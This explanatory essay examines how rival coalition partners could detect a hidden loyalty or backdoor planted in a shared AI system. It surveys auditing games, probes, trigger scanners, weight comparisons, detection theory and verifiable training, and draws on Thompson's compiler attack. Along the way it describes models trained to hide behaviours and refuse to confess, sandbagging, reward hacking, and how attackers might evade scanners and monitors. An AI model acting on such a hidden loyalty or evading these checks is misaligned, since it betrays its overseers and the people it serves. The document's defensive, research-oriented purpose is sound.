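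An auditor who can read the training data avoids the problem of evaluation awareness, because the data does not change when inspected. Lamerton and Roger gave random samples of their diluted training data to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and asked it to rate how concerning each conversation was from 1 to 5. They wanted to know whether a person who read only the conversations rated 5 would find a planted one.

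The person would have found a planted conversation in every case. Where planted conversations made up an eighth of the data, 5 of the 7 top-rated conversations were planted. At a sixteenth, it was 3 of 5, and at a thirty-second, 1 of 3, with the other two being explicit but innocent conversations from ordinary users. These samples are so small that the apparent decline shows little about how the method would perform on data with fewer planted examples. One in three, for instance, is compatible with a true share of anywhere from 6 to 79 per cent. More importantly, the person would have had to look at no more than seven conversations.

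The planted conversations were also very easy to recognise, because they showed an assistant giving practical advice on political violence. Lamerton and Roger reasonably say that a single one should be enough to start an investigation. A loyalty to one minister over another could be planted without such material. An example of the assistant writing a budget memo slightly too kind to the defence ministry looks like thousands of other memos, and a rater with no reason to think about the defence minister would probably give it a 1. Lamerton and Roger also warn that hidden signals like those that carried the preference for owls could escape this sort of monitoring altogether.

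The partners may also never see the training data, or may get an edited copy if the developer belongs to the faction. Even so, Lamerton and Roger conclude that black-box audits probably need to be combined with checks on the data and examination of the model's internals. In other auditing exercises, teams with access to the weights or the training data have done better than teams without it.

### From small models to the shared system

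The largest model in the experiment had 32 billion weights, and a coalition would probably use a much larger and more capable one. It is unclear whether that would help the auditor or the faction. The 32-billion-weight model applied its loyalty the most precisely, which should make a loyalty harder to find by chance. But when the auditor had full knowledge, fixed questions also exposed its loyalty more often than those of the smaller models, in 17 per cent of all answers and a third of answers to direct questions. In their earlier write-up, Lamerton and Roger suggested that more capable models might find it harder to hide a loyalty. The evidence is weak because the experiment used only three model sizes and small samples, and even the largest model was too small to show much about models that can recognise a test.

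Leading models probably make the auditor's job easier in one way, because they refuse requests for help with violence much more reliably than a model with 1.5 billion weights. A loyalty like the one to A would therefore stand out more against the original model's behaviour. Other differences favour the faction. Lamerton and Roger offer three possible reasons why their models activated less reliably with Petri: the models were too small to generalise, the training examples were not good enough, or the counter-examples had dampened the behaviour. A well-resourced faction could use a larger model and better training examples. Its loyalty would then work more reliably than theirs, although it would also appear more often when an auditor staged the right situation.

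The experiment may also overstate how well an auditor would do in a coalition, because the act it involved was so conspicuous. When the loyalty to A activated, the model gave an answer that would shock any reader. In a coalition, the model might instead write a briefing that leaves out the finance minister's best argument. Petri's standard scales cover behavior such as deception and cooperation with misuse, and one weak briefing would probably not register on them. The partners would have to compare many briefings with the names swapped, and like an owner checking his own work, they might need about 150 disputes to confirm a moderate bias.

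## Finding a hidden loyalty from the model's internals, its original copy and its training records

A partner who obtains the shared system's weights can run it on his own computers and record its activations. As the model processes a text, each of its layers (the successive stages of its calculation) produces a long list of these numbers, which the next layer uses. A white-box audit can examine both the weights and the activations, which a partner who can only log in cannot see. If the partner with the weights also has a reference copy, an earlier version that he has reason to think is untampered, he can compare the two. The evidence on how well these methods work comes from auditing games, test models and mathematical proofs.

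### Auditing games and benchmarks

In an auditing game, researchers hide a behaviour in a model and ask teams to find it without telling them what it is. Marks and colleagues ran one for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model had learned reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and they had trained it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective.

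Three of the four teams succeeded, but a sample that small is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19 to 99 per cent. The model also did not favour anyone in particular, so no team had to work out who benefited. In another 2025 game, run by Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify models that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse than they could. Sandbagging is closer to what a faction might want, since it could include writing slightly weak briefings for one minister.

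A team can play such a game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore gave the auditor's job to an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. They built 56 test models from Meta's Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion weights. Each was trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, with four training methods used for each behaviour. One behaviour was a secret loyalty to Russia, a subtle preference for its geopolitical interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses. A run succeeded if an AI judge found any of the ten correct.

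| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Type of tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 35.5% |
| Summaries of automated Petri conversations | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Changes to the activations meant to make the model more honest | White-box | 22.3% |
| A helper model that starts the tested model's answers | Black-box | 51.6% |
| A helper model that has the tested model write the user's messages | Black-box | 53.2% |
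| A helper model that has the tested model continue plain text | Black-box | 58.0% |

White-box tools did worse than these helper models. On the easiest models to audit, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40 to 47 per cent. On the models trained most strongly not to confess, they lowered it by about four percentage points. A partner with only a chat window could use neither white-box tools nor the best black-box tools, which require control over the format of the model's input. But the developer might grant that control more readily than a copy of the weights.

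Another of the 14 behaviours is closer to a betrayal within a coalition than the loyalty to Russia is. The models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally, much as a shared system might keep assuring the finance minister's staff that all was well. The agent rarely found this through chat, and no white-box tool helped. When the agent had the models write the user's messages, they invented users who worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

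White-box tools did help with a model that was sceptical about regulating AI. The agent exposed this scepticism in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, and in 8 of 16 when it could use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into separate features that people can often label. The features pointed to AI governance, so the agent asked about AI policy. Two of the black-box tools did better, exposing the scepticism in 15 of 16 runs.

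Sheshadri and colleagues found it harder to think of the right hypothesis than to check one. Coalition partners have an advantage because they start with a short list of suspects. But a partner given ten guesses would still have to test them all, and some tools produce false leads. For example, models that the researchers had adjusted to be more honest often admitted to faults they did not have.

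Success rates on a real system could be lower or higher than these. The test models had received narrow extra training, which tends to leave traces that are easy to read, and a developer's ordinary training might blur those traces. But Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a more capable agent might use the same tools better.

### Probes that watch for the moment of betrayal

A linear probe is a simple test of a model's activations. Researchers collect pairs of texts that differ in one respect, such as an answer that admits to planning harm and an answer that denies it. They run the model on both groups, record the activations at one layer, and average them for each group. They then subtract one average from the other to get a list of numbers called a direction. To score a new text, they multiply each of its activations by the matching number in the direction and add up the results. The probe flags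 the text if the score exceeds a threshold.

Suppose a layer had just two activations. They average 3 and 1 for harmful texts, and 1 and 1 for harmless ones, so the direction is the difference, 2 and 0. A new text with activations of 2.8 and 5 scores 2 × 2.8 + 0 × 5 = 5.6, and one with activations of 1.1 and 5 scores 2.2. If the threshold is 4, halfway between the two groups' average scores, only the first text raises an alarm. The arithmetic is the same for real layers, which have thousands of activations.

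In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested probes on sleeper-agent models, which misbehave when they meet a trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports an AUROC above 99 per cent for these probes. This means that, given one random case in which the model was about to misbehave and one random normal case, the probe would score the first higher more than 99 times in 100. Some of the probes worked even though the researchers built them from general pairs of texts that did not contain the trigger.

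*LLM Forensics* (2026), a later paper from the French research institute Inria, supports part of this finding. It studied models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a fixed sequence of words, the trigger. Features inside the models separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch, so an auditor who disabled one of them might leave the hidden behaviour in place.

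Researchers disagree about how useful probes are in practice. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) objects that such methods need prompts that already set off the backdoor, which an auditor will not have. This holds for an audit before the system is deployed, since a probe has nothing to detect while the loyalty is dormant. It matters less if the partners keep a probe running on the live system. The probe could then halt the system when a faction used its trigger, provided somebody outside the faction received the alarm.

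A live probe could also raise far more false alarms than real ones, because almost all requests are innocent. Suppose it catches 99 per cent of betrayals and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of normal requests. If the system handles 100,000 requests a month and ten of them are betrayals, the partners will get about 1,000 false alarms and ten real ones. Raising the probe's threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the probe would then miss more betrayals.

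A general allegiance is harder to detect than a trigger. A trigger is an unusual input with an unusual effect, so it is likely to produce activations that stand out. A system that favours the defence minister uses the same knowledge of him as an honest system does: who he is, what he wants and whom he opposes. A probe trained to detect that knowledge would flag every mention of him. A probe for deceit might work if the model represents its slanted briefing as deceitful, but the model may have learned to treat the minister's case as the better one.

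None of these experiments tested probes on a loyalty to a person. The *Compositional Threat Analysis* paper adds that a probe may fail on a different family of models, or against an attacker who knows which probe the defenders use.

### Microsoft's trigger scanner

Trying every possible four-word phrase would take centuries, as calculated earlier. In February 2026 Microsoft published a scanner that avoids most of this search. *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (Microsoft, 2026) describes three signals the scanner uses.

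Auditors can look for three signs of tampering. The first appears in attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of the input most influence the model's next word. A tampered model processes its trigger almost separately from the rest of the request, and its answer then becomes unusually predictable. Second, tampered models tend to repeat the examples used to plant the backdoor, often with the trigger included. Auditors can prompt this by giving the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message. Third, a fragment or slightly wrong version of the trigger often works too.

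The scanner collects 510 outputs from the model and picks out recurring fragments of text. It ranks them by how much they disturb the model's attention, make its answers more predictable and shift those answers away from its usual ones. It then adds the ten highest-ranked fragments to ordinary prompts and measures how much the answers change.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 models with known backdoors, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion weights. It detected 36 of the 41 that gave a fixed hostile reply (88 per cent) and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code. In one of these five, it found a phrase that activated the backdoor but looked nothing like the real trigger. It flagged none of 13 clean models, though with so few the true rate of false alarms could be as high as one in five. The researchers also ran two earlier scanners on their models, and both detected fewer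 backdoors than their developers had claimed. Microsoft's figures might also fall when others repeat the tests.

Microsoft says the scanner needs the model's files, so it cannot check a system that the partners can reach only over the internet. The company also says the scanner works best on backdoors that always give the same response and may miss other kinds. Bullwinkel and colleagues mainly tested fixed triggers, and they note that an attacker who planned for the scanner might make a trigger harder to find. Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

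A trigger that depends on meaning is much harder to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose hidden behaviour appears when a user seems obsessed with a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Of 512 outputs the researchers collected from this model, only one related to the trigger, and it would not have set off the behaviour. Their scoring method ranked that output second, but the outputs ranked first and third were meaningless strings of numbers, so an auditor would have needed some idea of what to look for.

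Coalition partners might well know which harmful act they fear, such as a command system refusing the finance minister's orders, but not what would trigger it. Qin, Hua and colleagues, in a post on the Alignment Forum, assumed an auditor with the same knowledge and looked inside the model for the trigger. Their method recovered triggers based on meaning in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

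The scanner's last step, deciding whether a fragment changes the model's behaviour, is also a problem for a general allegiance. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for fixed replies and another for insecure code. A coalition would need a measure of favouritism, which would have the same difficulty as swapping ministers' names in a test.

### Comparing the system with a reference copy

A digital fingerprint shows whether anyone has changed the model's weights, and a reference copy shows which ones. The auditor subtracts each weight in the reference copy from the matching weight in the current system. Every difference is zero if nobody has changed the model, and otherwise the pattern of differences may show how somebody changed it.

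In November 2026 Microsoft researchers demonstrated a change that this method should catch. They altered fewer than ten of a model's neurons, the small units that make up its layers, without retraining it. The resulting AI agent behaved normally in tests but ran an attacker's command when a trigger appeared. ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* reports that the trigger could be as ordinary as a change of date. In a coalition, that date could be the day a president's term ends. Microsoft said it had not seen anyone use the technique.

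Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a principal researcher at Microsoft, said that advanced AI agents can spot such edits if asked to look. But he said that no scan can prove a model safe and that reliable detection requires comparison with the original weights. Microsoft advises organisations to compare every version of a model with its declared base model, before deployment and after each update, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*. An implanted neuron usually shows up as a large change to a few weights, whereas legitimate fine-tuning changes the weights broadly.

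Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at Exabeam, criticised Microsoft for recommending AI auditors without giving detection rates, false-positive rates or costs. This is a fair criticism of the article he was discussing, but the research paper, *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), does report error rates. Defences built by AI agents detected 91.4 per cent of the edited models without a reference copy, and wrongly flagged 9.7 per cent of models.

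Whether a 9.7 per cent false-positive rate is tolerable depends on how common tampering is. In the earlier inspection game, the faction planted a loyalty in about 11 per cent of new models. If it used edits of this kind at that rate, just over half of the flagged models would contain a loyalty. If only 1 per cent of models contained one, about 9 per cent of the flagged models would, and the partners would usually be accusing somebody over a clean model. Comparing flagged models with a reference copy could settle many of these cases, which may be what Papailiopoulos meant by reliable detection.

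Kirkwood also objected that catching experimental edits does not show that the method would catch an attacker who designs around the scanner. The paper's error rates do not measure this, because the researchers tested edits of a kind they understood and a faction would choose its own edits.

A loyalty trained into the model is harder to see in such a comparison, because any fine-tuning, including a legitimate update, changes weights throughout the model. The partners might learn more by running both versions on the same texts and comparing the activations. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues, who gave an AI agent the differences between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. The agent identified the subject of the fine-tuning much more accurately than agents that could only question the model. If an update that was supposed to improve translation turned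 out to concern defence budgets, the partners would have a reason to ask for the training data.

Subtracting one model's weights from another's works only when both are versions of the same model. If the coalition replaces its system with one pretrained from scratch, the old and new weights do not correspond, and the old copy is useful only for comparing behaviour.

### When no copy is old enough

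The faction may have planted its loyalty before anyone else had access to the system, as in the AI Futures Project story. The partners' oldest copy would then already contain it, so comparing that copy with the current system would reveal later edits but not the original loyalty.

The partners should first ask whether the developer built on a model published by another organisation, as many do. If so, they can download their own copy of that model, which predates the faction's work, though they still have to trust the organisation that made it. If the developer did its own pretraining, no such copy exists.

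Training records could partly replace the missing copy. If the developer kept the fine-tuning data and settings, the partners could repeat the fine-tuning from the same starting version, which takes much less computing power than pretraining. The result would not be identical to the current system, but it should behave similarly. If the current system favours the defence minister and the repeated version does not, somebody has probably changed the model outside the recorded process. If both favour him, the cause may lie in the recorded data, which the partners can search, or in the starting version. Nobody has tried this on a hidden loyalty. A developer who belonged to the faction could also hand over edited records, although the repeated version might then differ from the current system and expose the edit.

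The records would also help the partners judge how far to trust an audit. In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment, the average success rate across tools was 51.3 per cent for the models that were easiest to audit and 22.2 per cent for the hardest. The easiest had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, while the hardest had learned from example conversations and had been trained most strongly not to confess. For the hardest group, no tool beat chat alone by more than about two percentage points. A clean result is therefore much less reassuring if the records show that a model learned mainly from example conversations, as ordinary assistants often do.

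Without a reference copy or records, the partners can still scan the weights, but at best with error rates like those in *Lazare, veni foras*. They can also try to remove a loyalty without finding it. The *Compositional Threat Analysis* paper mentions targeted latent adversarial training, in which trainers disturb a model's activations to provoke bad behaviour and then train the model to behave well anyway. This improved backdoor removal in the tested models without requiring the trainers to know the trigger. The partners would still struggle to tell whether they had removed the loyalty or only suppressed it.

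### What a defender could detect in principle

If the partners have only the model, better tools might still find a hidden loyalty that today's tools miss. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied the limits of detection by modeling it as a game between an attacker and a defender.

The game concerns a function that answers yes or no to any input, like a command system that accepts or refuses orders. The attacker chooses a function and the range of inputs it will normally receive. The trigger is then drawn at random from those inputs. The attacker writes an altered function that gives the opposite answer to the trigger and differs from the original on at most a small fraction, ε, of normal inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with its trigger, with equal probability.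 He can read the whole function and must decide which pair he has, which he would get right half the time by guessing.

The defender's best general strategy is to predict the answer independently. He takes a sample of normal inputs, looks up the function's answers, learns a rule from them and uses the rule to predict the answer to the suspicious input. Because the attacker could change only a very small number of answers, most samples will contain none of the changed ones. He repeats this with fresh samples and takes the majority prediction. If it differs from the function's actual answer, he concludes that the input is a trigger.

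How well this works depends on how flexible the functions are. Christiano and colleagues measure flexibility by the VC dimension, *d*, which is the largest number of inputs for which the functions can produce every pattern of yes and no answers. They prove that a defender with unlimited computing power can be almost certain of winning if and only if ε is very small compared with 1/d. Their argument implies that the defender loses at most about 15dε of the time. If d is 100 and the altered function differs on one input in a million, that is 0.15 per cent. If d is ten billion, which is plausible for a large neural network, the guarantee is better than guessing only when the functions differ on fewer than about one input in 300 billion.

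Real defenders also have limited time. Christiano and colleagues show that if an algorithm can learn a class of functions quickly from examples, a fast defence exists for that class too. Defence can even be easier than learning, as it is for decision trees, which are flow charts of yes-or-no questions. An attacker who wants to change very few of a tree's answers has to work at the end of a long branch, so the defender only has to check how long a branch the suspicious input follows. But Christiano and colleagues also prove, under two cryptographic assumptions, that no fast defence works in general for circuits, which can represent almost any practical computation.

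The favourable results depend on conditions that a coalition may not meet. Most importantly, the attacker must have a method that works for a randomly chosen trigger. Christiano and colleagues explain that if attackers could choose their own trigger, planting an undetectable backdoor would be too easy. A faction would choose its own, such as a succession crisis or a phrase that only its members know. The defender in the game also judges one particular input, so the results apply to screening each order as it arrives and are of little help in inspecting a model in advance. The game does not cover a general allegiance that affects many everyday answers, because the altered system would differ from the original too often.

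Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are undetectable even to an auditor with complete access to the model.

The partners are in a better position if the faction can only plant examples in the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that the faction cannot use such examples to install a trigger rule that is easy for it to use but impossible in principle for others to work out. The model has to learn the rule from the examples, so the faction can't install a rule that is too hard to learn. If the model can learn the rule, a defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the faction used can learn it too by repeating the training. In experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights,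 Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked and resisted reconstruction.

The proof does not cover direct edits to the weights, the kind of change a reference copy exposes best. The defender must also find the labelled examples, and Kaneko warns that this can be hard if the trigger is rare or disguised. Complete training records might contain these examples. If the faction has destroyed the records, the partners would have to collect examples by observing the trigger in use, and they would get only one if the faction needs to use it only once.

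## How rival partners could check a system that none of them trusts

The auditors in the experiments described so far wanted only to find the hidden behaviour. In a ruling coalition, the people with the most reason to examine the shared system are the rivals of whoever may have tampered with it, and each of them might also want to control it. Nobody has run an auditing exercise with auditors like these. The evidence comes from research on corrupted software and on verifying how a developer trained a model, and from two cases in which customers relied for years on rigged equipment.

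### What a rival could do with the access

A rival partner knows the suspects and the disputes that matter, and may be powerful enough to demand the weights and the training records. He also has less reason than the developer's own staff to hope that the audit finds nothing.

An auditor who can alter the weights could insert a hidden loyalty of his own during the audit. The partners can prevent this fairly easily by having him examine a copy on a separate machine and wiping that machine afterwards. They can also compare the digital fingerprint of the system in service before and after the audit.

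False accusations are harder to guard against. Leading questions often elicit false confessions of loyalty from models, so a partner who wanted to discredit the defence minister could collect damaging transcripts in an afternoon. He could also train a loyalty into a private copy and present it as the shared system. The others should ignore a finding until a second partner has repeated the test on a copy whose fingerprint matches that of the system in service.

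That rule would not stop a partner from planting a crude loyalty to the defence minister in the shared system and "discovering" it later. Tests on the right copy would reveal the loyalty every time, even though the minister was innocent. Only the training records could show who made the change.

An auditor who finds a trigger may prefer to say nothing. Suppose he is one of three partners who each hold a third of the power. If he reports the trigger and the coalition expels the culprit, the two who remain have half each. If he keeps it for himself, suppose it has a 70 per cent chance of giving him all the power, and that he still has his third if it fails. Keeping it is then worth 0.7 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.8 to him, or −1 if his partners catch him. He does better by keeping it if he thinks his chance of being caught is below about 17 per cent. In a coalition of two he would be less tempted, because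 exposing his only rival might give him all the power.

Two partners who distrust each other should audit the system together, on a machine that records the session and sends the results to all the partners at once, so that neither would learn a trigger alone. This is slower, and the two could still collude.

### Banerjee's reasons for optimism

Banerjee argues that hidden loyalties are easier to defend against than harmful goals that a model acquires by accident. One of his reasons, that there are few plausible principals, applies well to a coalition. Four others depend on arrangements that a coalition may not have.

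Banerjee suggests that defenders could rehearse the attack by training a loyalty into a copy of the model, studying the traces it leaves and looking for the same traces in the real system. He assumes the defenders have at least as much skill and computing power as the attacker. If one partner's company builds the coalition's only system, that company probably has most of both. A partner who managed to rehearse the attack would still be guessing how the faction had trained in its loyalty. In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment, audits succeeded less than half as often against the training method that was hardest to audit as against the easiest. The partner's rivals would also find it hard to tell whether he was making tampered models for practice or for use.

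Banerjee points out that an attacker has to tell his AI helper what he wants, but this helps the other partners only if they can see those requests. If the principal's company controls the logs, he can withhold the incriminating ones. Even if all the partners held the logs, they would miss any work the faction did with another AI system or with human engineers.

Models from different companies could check one another, since one person is unlikely to have tampered with all of them. Banerjee imagines Claude, Gemini and GPT working on the same problem and flagging discrepancies. A coalition with only one system cannot make this comparison, and Banerjee thinks one company will more likely than not pull ahead of all the others. A coalition may also have several systems only because each partner brought his own, in which case each system's most likely hidden loyalty is to the partner who brought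 it. If the defence and finance ministers' systems disagree about a budget, each minister can blame the other's system.

A model from outside the coalition would be better for checking the system. The partners may refuse to send cabinet papers to a foreign company, but some developers publish their models' weights, so the partners could run those models on their own computers. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several providers, which would give them more systems to compare.

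Banerjee also argues that defenders have to catch each attacker only once, because a company can dismiss a researcher who plants a loyalty and lock him out for good. He concedes that this works less well against states. It also works badly against a partner whom the others cannot dismiss, such as a defence minister with the army behind him. Even if the others do remove him, the engineers who helped him may stay. And if someone framed him, they will have removed an innocent man and left the attacker in the coalition.

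### Thompson's compiler

Kwon and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that attackers can compromise safety monitors for AI systems, so partners need audit tools from a source independent of whoever trains the system. Those tools are also software, so partners still have to decide whether to trust the people who made them.

Programmers faced a version of this problem decades ago. They write software as readable source code, and a program called a compiler translates it into machine instructions that few people can read. Developers often write a compiler in the language it translates, then use the old version to build the new one. Thompson (1984) showed in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* how an attacker could exploit this practice.

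Thompson began with a harmless example. He wanted the compiler for the programming language C to accept a new symbol for a vertical tab, but the existing compiler did not recognise it. He put the tab's numerical code, 11, into the compiler's source code and built a new compiler. He could then delete the number from the source code, because the new compiler already contained it and would copy it into each later version it compiled.

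Thompson planted a back door in the same way. One alteration made the compiler recognise the Unix program that checks passwords and add a password of his own, which let him log in as any user. Another made it recognise its own source code and put both alterations into the new compiler. After building the compiler once from the altered source, he restored the clean source. Anyone who read the source of either program would find nothing wrong, yet every later compiler would still contain the back door.

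A model with a hidden loyalty could secretly train its successor to serve the same principal. The partners could read every line of the training code and find nothing, because the loyalty would enter through training examples written by the older model.

Wheeler reports in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that Thompson's own planted compiler eventually failed because he had made a mistake that caused it to grow by one byte each time its users recompiled it. They noticed the growth and experimented until they broke the part that reproduced itself, though Thompson is not sure they ever realised what they had found. Wheeler warns against expecting future attackers to make such mistakes.

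### Wheeler's defence, step by step

Wheeler developed a defence in his doctoral dissertation of 2009, from a short suggestion by the programmer Henry Spencer. Suppose a developer supplies a compiler, A, as machine code. The developer also supplies the source code of A and of the older compiler, P, that it used to build A. The check has four steps:

1. Rebuild A in exactly the way the developer describes, to confirm that this process gives the same file.
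2. Take another compiler, T, from a different origin, and use it to translate the source of P. This produces a new copy of P that the developer's own compilers had no part in making.
3. Use the new copy of P to translate the source of A.
4. Compare the result, bit by bit, with the A that the developer supplied.

T translates differently from the developer's compilers, so the new copy of P will differ from the original. But both come from the same source, so they should produce identical output from identical input. If the result of step 3 matches A, then A's machine code corresponds to its source. If A contains a back door that its source does not show, like Thompson's, the result of step 3 will lack it and the files will differ.

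The check works even if T contains a back door of its own, provided the back door does not affect how T translates P and A. To escape the check, an attacker would have to corrupt T to match, and the defender can choose T after the attack or write it himself. Wheeler proved formally that the method works under stated assumptions and tried it on four compilers. These included GCC, which is large and widely used, and a deliberately corrupted compiler, which the method exposed.

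The developers of GNU Mes, a small compiler meant as a trustworthy starting point for building other software, later also used the method. They rebuilt their compiler on three systems with three versions of GCC and got an identical file each time. Wheeler calls the added confidence limited because the three systems shared many components. Rival partners would have the same problem if they bought their checking tools from the same supplier.

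A match also doesn't show that the source is free of malicious code. People still have to read it, but Wheeler points out that programmers are used to reading source code.

### The equivalent for a model

A model's training data, code and settings correspond to source code, and its weights correspond to machine code. The computers and software that run the training act as the compiler, as does any older model that wrote training examples. To apply Wheeler's method, the partners would retrain the older model from its records, using software and machines from another supplier. They would then have it write the examples again, retrain the current system on them and compare the new weights with the originals. Nobody has reported doing this with a shared system.

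One obstacle is that computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them affects the result. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010. Different processors add in different orders, so two runs of the same training end with slightly different weights and fail a bit-by-bit comparison even if nobody tampered with either.

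*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 1.6 billion weights whose pretraining others can replay exactly. The training software does its arithmetic in a fixed order on every type of machine, and the order of the data does not depend on how many machines take part. The team published the data, the code, the weights at every hundredth step and a fingerprint for each step. An auditor can replay a step on an ordinary computer and check whether its fingerprint matches the published one. Replaying the whole run on one machine would take too long, so the team wants many auditors to share the steps.

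Rival partners could divide the steps in the same way, but a faction would approve any tampering in its own share. Each step therefore needs at least one more checker than the number of partners who might be conspiring. If there are four partners and at most one might be conspiring, two of them replay each step, and each partner covers half the run. Checking a random sample would take less computation but be less reliable. If the faction had tampered with ten steps and the partners replayed a random tenth of the run, they would have a 65 per cent chance of replaying at least one tampered step.

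The bigger burden is the training itself, which took about five times as long as with ordinary software. If a replay takes as long as the original step, training once and replaying everything twice would take about 15 times as much computing time as an ordinary run. Donaghy and colleagues work for Gensyn, the company that owns the arithmetic software, so an auditor who uses it has to trust Gensyn much as Thompson's victims trusted their compiler. To follow Wheeler, the partners would want a second version that somebody else wrote.

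Other researchers have tried to make runs repeatable without slowing them as much. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports replication of training runs across three types of NVIDIA processor when trainer and auditor use the same random numbers. *Hawkeye* (2026) describes a way to reproduce an NVIDIA processor's matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. The auditor needs to know only which type of NVIDIA processor did the work. Matrix multiplication is the main operation in training, but a full run also involves other operations.

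Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for checks that did not require repeating the whole training run. The developer gives the auditor the training data in the order it was used, the training code and a series of saved weights. The auditor reruns a few stretches of training and tests the rest using the fact that a model does unusually well on text it has just trained on, an advantage that then fades. Each saved version should therefore show the largest advantage on the data that the developer says came immediately before it. If it does not, the developer may have invented that part of the record.

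These checks can add as little as 1.3 per cent to the computation needed for training. But Choi and colleagues accept that an efficient check will almost certainly miss a false record that differs from the truth in only a few data points. Souly and colleagues needed only a few hundred documents to install a simple trigger in their experiments. Efficient checks might therefore catch a faction that had invented a large part of the training record, but miss one that had only left out its planted examples.

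Another obstacle is that no other model can do T's job. Any correct compiler can translate the source of P, because the programming language defines what the source means. No such standard defines the right way to write 10,000 training examples, so a different model would write different ones, and the successor would differ even without tampering. The partners would have to go back through every earlier model that had helped to train the next, back to one trained without such help.

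Even a perfect match would prove only that the weights came from the recorded data. Donaghy and colleagues say their method lets an auditor be certain which biases may be present in the model. That claim seems too strong, because nobody can read hundreds of billions of words, and experiments with number sequences have shown that training data can pass on traits no reader would notice.

Partners could still insist on exact replay for fine-tuning, where a faction is more likely to insert a hidden loyalty. Fine-tuning is smaller in scale, so a fivefold slowdown might be tolerable and the data would be easier to search.

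### Crypto AG and Juniper

Governments relied on rigged technology long before AI models existed. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought the company and had it sell weakened machines to most of its customers so that the two agencies could read their messages. The BND gave up its share in the early 1990s because it feared exposure, and the CIA stayed until 2018. The operation became public in February 2020, when The Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF reported on a secret CIA history of it.

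Some customers had been suspicious for decades. After the Falklands war of 1982, Argentina questioned the security of its Crypto AG machines, and a company mathematician who knew they were rigged flew to Buenos Aires and reassured its officials. Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman in 1992 and held him for nine months. The Baltimore Sun published allegations of rigging in 1995. Many governments kept buying the machines, and the full story emerged from documents and insiders, not from a customer's inspection of a machine. Partners whose only expert advice about the shared system comes from the company that built it are in Argentina's position.

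An intruder appears to have taken over a weakness that someone else may have created in network equipment made by Juniper Networks, an American company. From 2008, some Juniper firewalls used a random-number method called Dual EC to encrypt traffic. The method relies on a fixed constant, and whoever chose the constant could hold a matching secret that let them read the traffic. Cryptographers had suspected since 2007 that the US National Security Agency held such a secret for the standard version. Juniper used a different constant and has never fully explained where it came from.

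In 2012 intruders replaced Juniper's constant with another, which probably let them read the traffic. Juniper found the change during an internal code review and announced it in December 2015. Its first repair restored the old constant, and it promised to remove Dual EC only later. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that Juniper had adopted Dual EC at the Pentagon's request and that investigators had linked the intruders to China. Nobody has shown publicly that an American agency used the weakness.

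A faction's trigger could likewise end up in a rival's hands, and the faction might not notice until it tried to use the trigger. These two cases are weak evidence of how long rigged technology usually lasts, because the public never hears of undiscovered cases. Encryption is also easier to check than a model, since experts can work out exactly what an encryption method does.

### Sharing copies, records and tools

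Partners would find it easiest to agree on safeguards before any of them has a hidden loyalty to protect. Forethought similarly argues that even the most powerful leaders have good reason to support strong protections against coups while they don't know who would benefit if there were none.

The easiest safeguard is to give every partner the fingerprints of each version of the system, its training data and its logs. The fingerprints reveal nothing about the contents, but they let the other partners detect when someone later hands over an edited file as the original.

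Reference copies are more sensitive, because a partner with a full copy of the weights could leave the coalition and run the system himself. The partners could encrypt the copy and use secret sharing, a standard cryptographic method, to divide the key so that any two of the three can open it. No partner could then open the copy alone or block an audit by refusing to cooperate. They should keep old versions as well as the current one, so that they can compare weights and repeat old audits when better tests become available.

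The partners also need a place to inspect the system. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a neutral cluster of computers that both the developer and the people checking its work trust. The developer first verifies that the cluster cannot communicate with the outside world and has no permanent storage. The cluster then runs the checks without disclosing the weights or the data. In a coalition, the same arrangement would stop an auditor from keeping a copy of the weights. But the partners would have to agree on who builds the cluster, and it should release its results to all of them at the same time.

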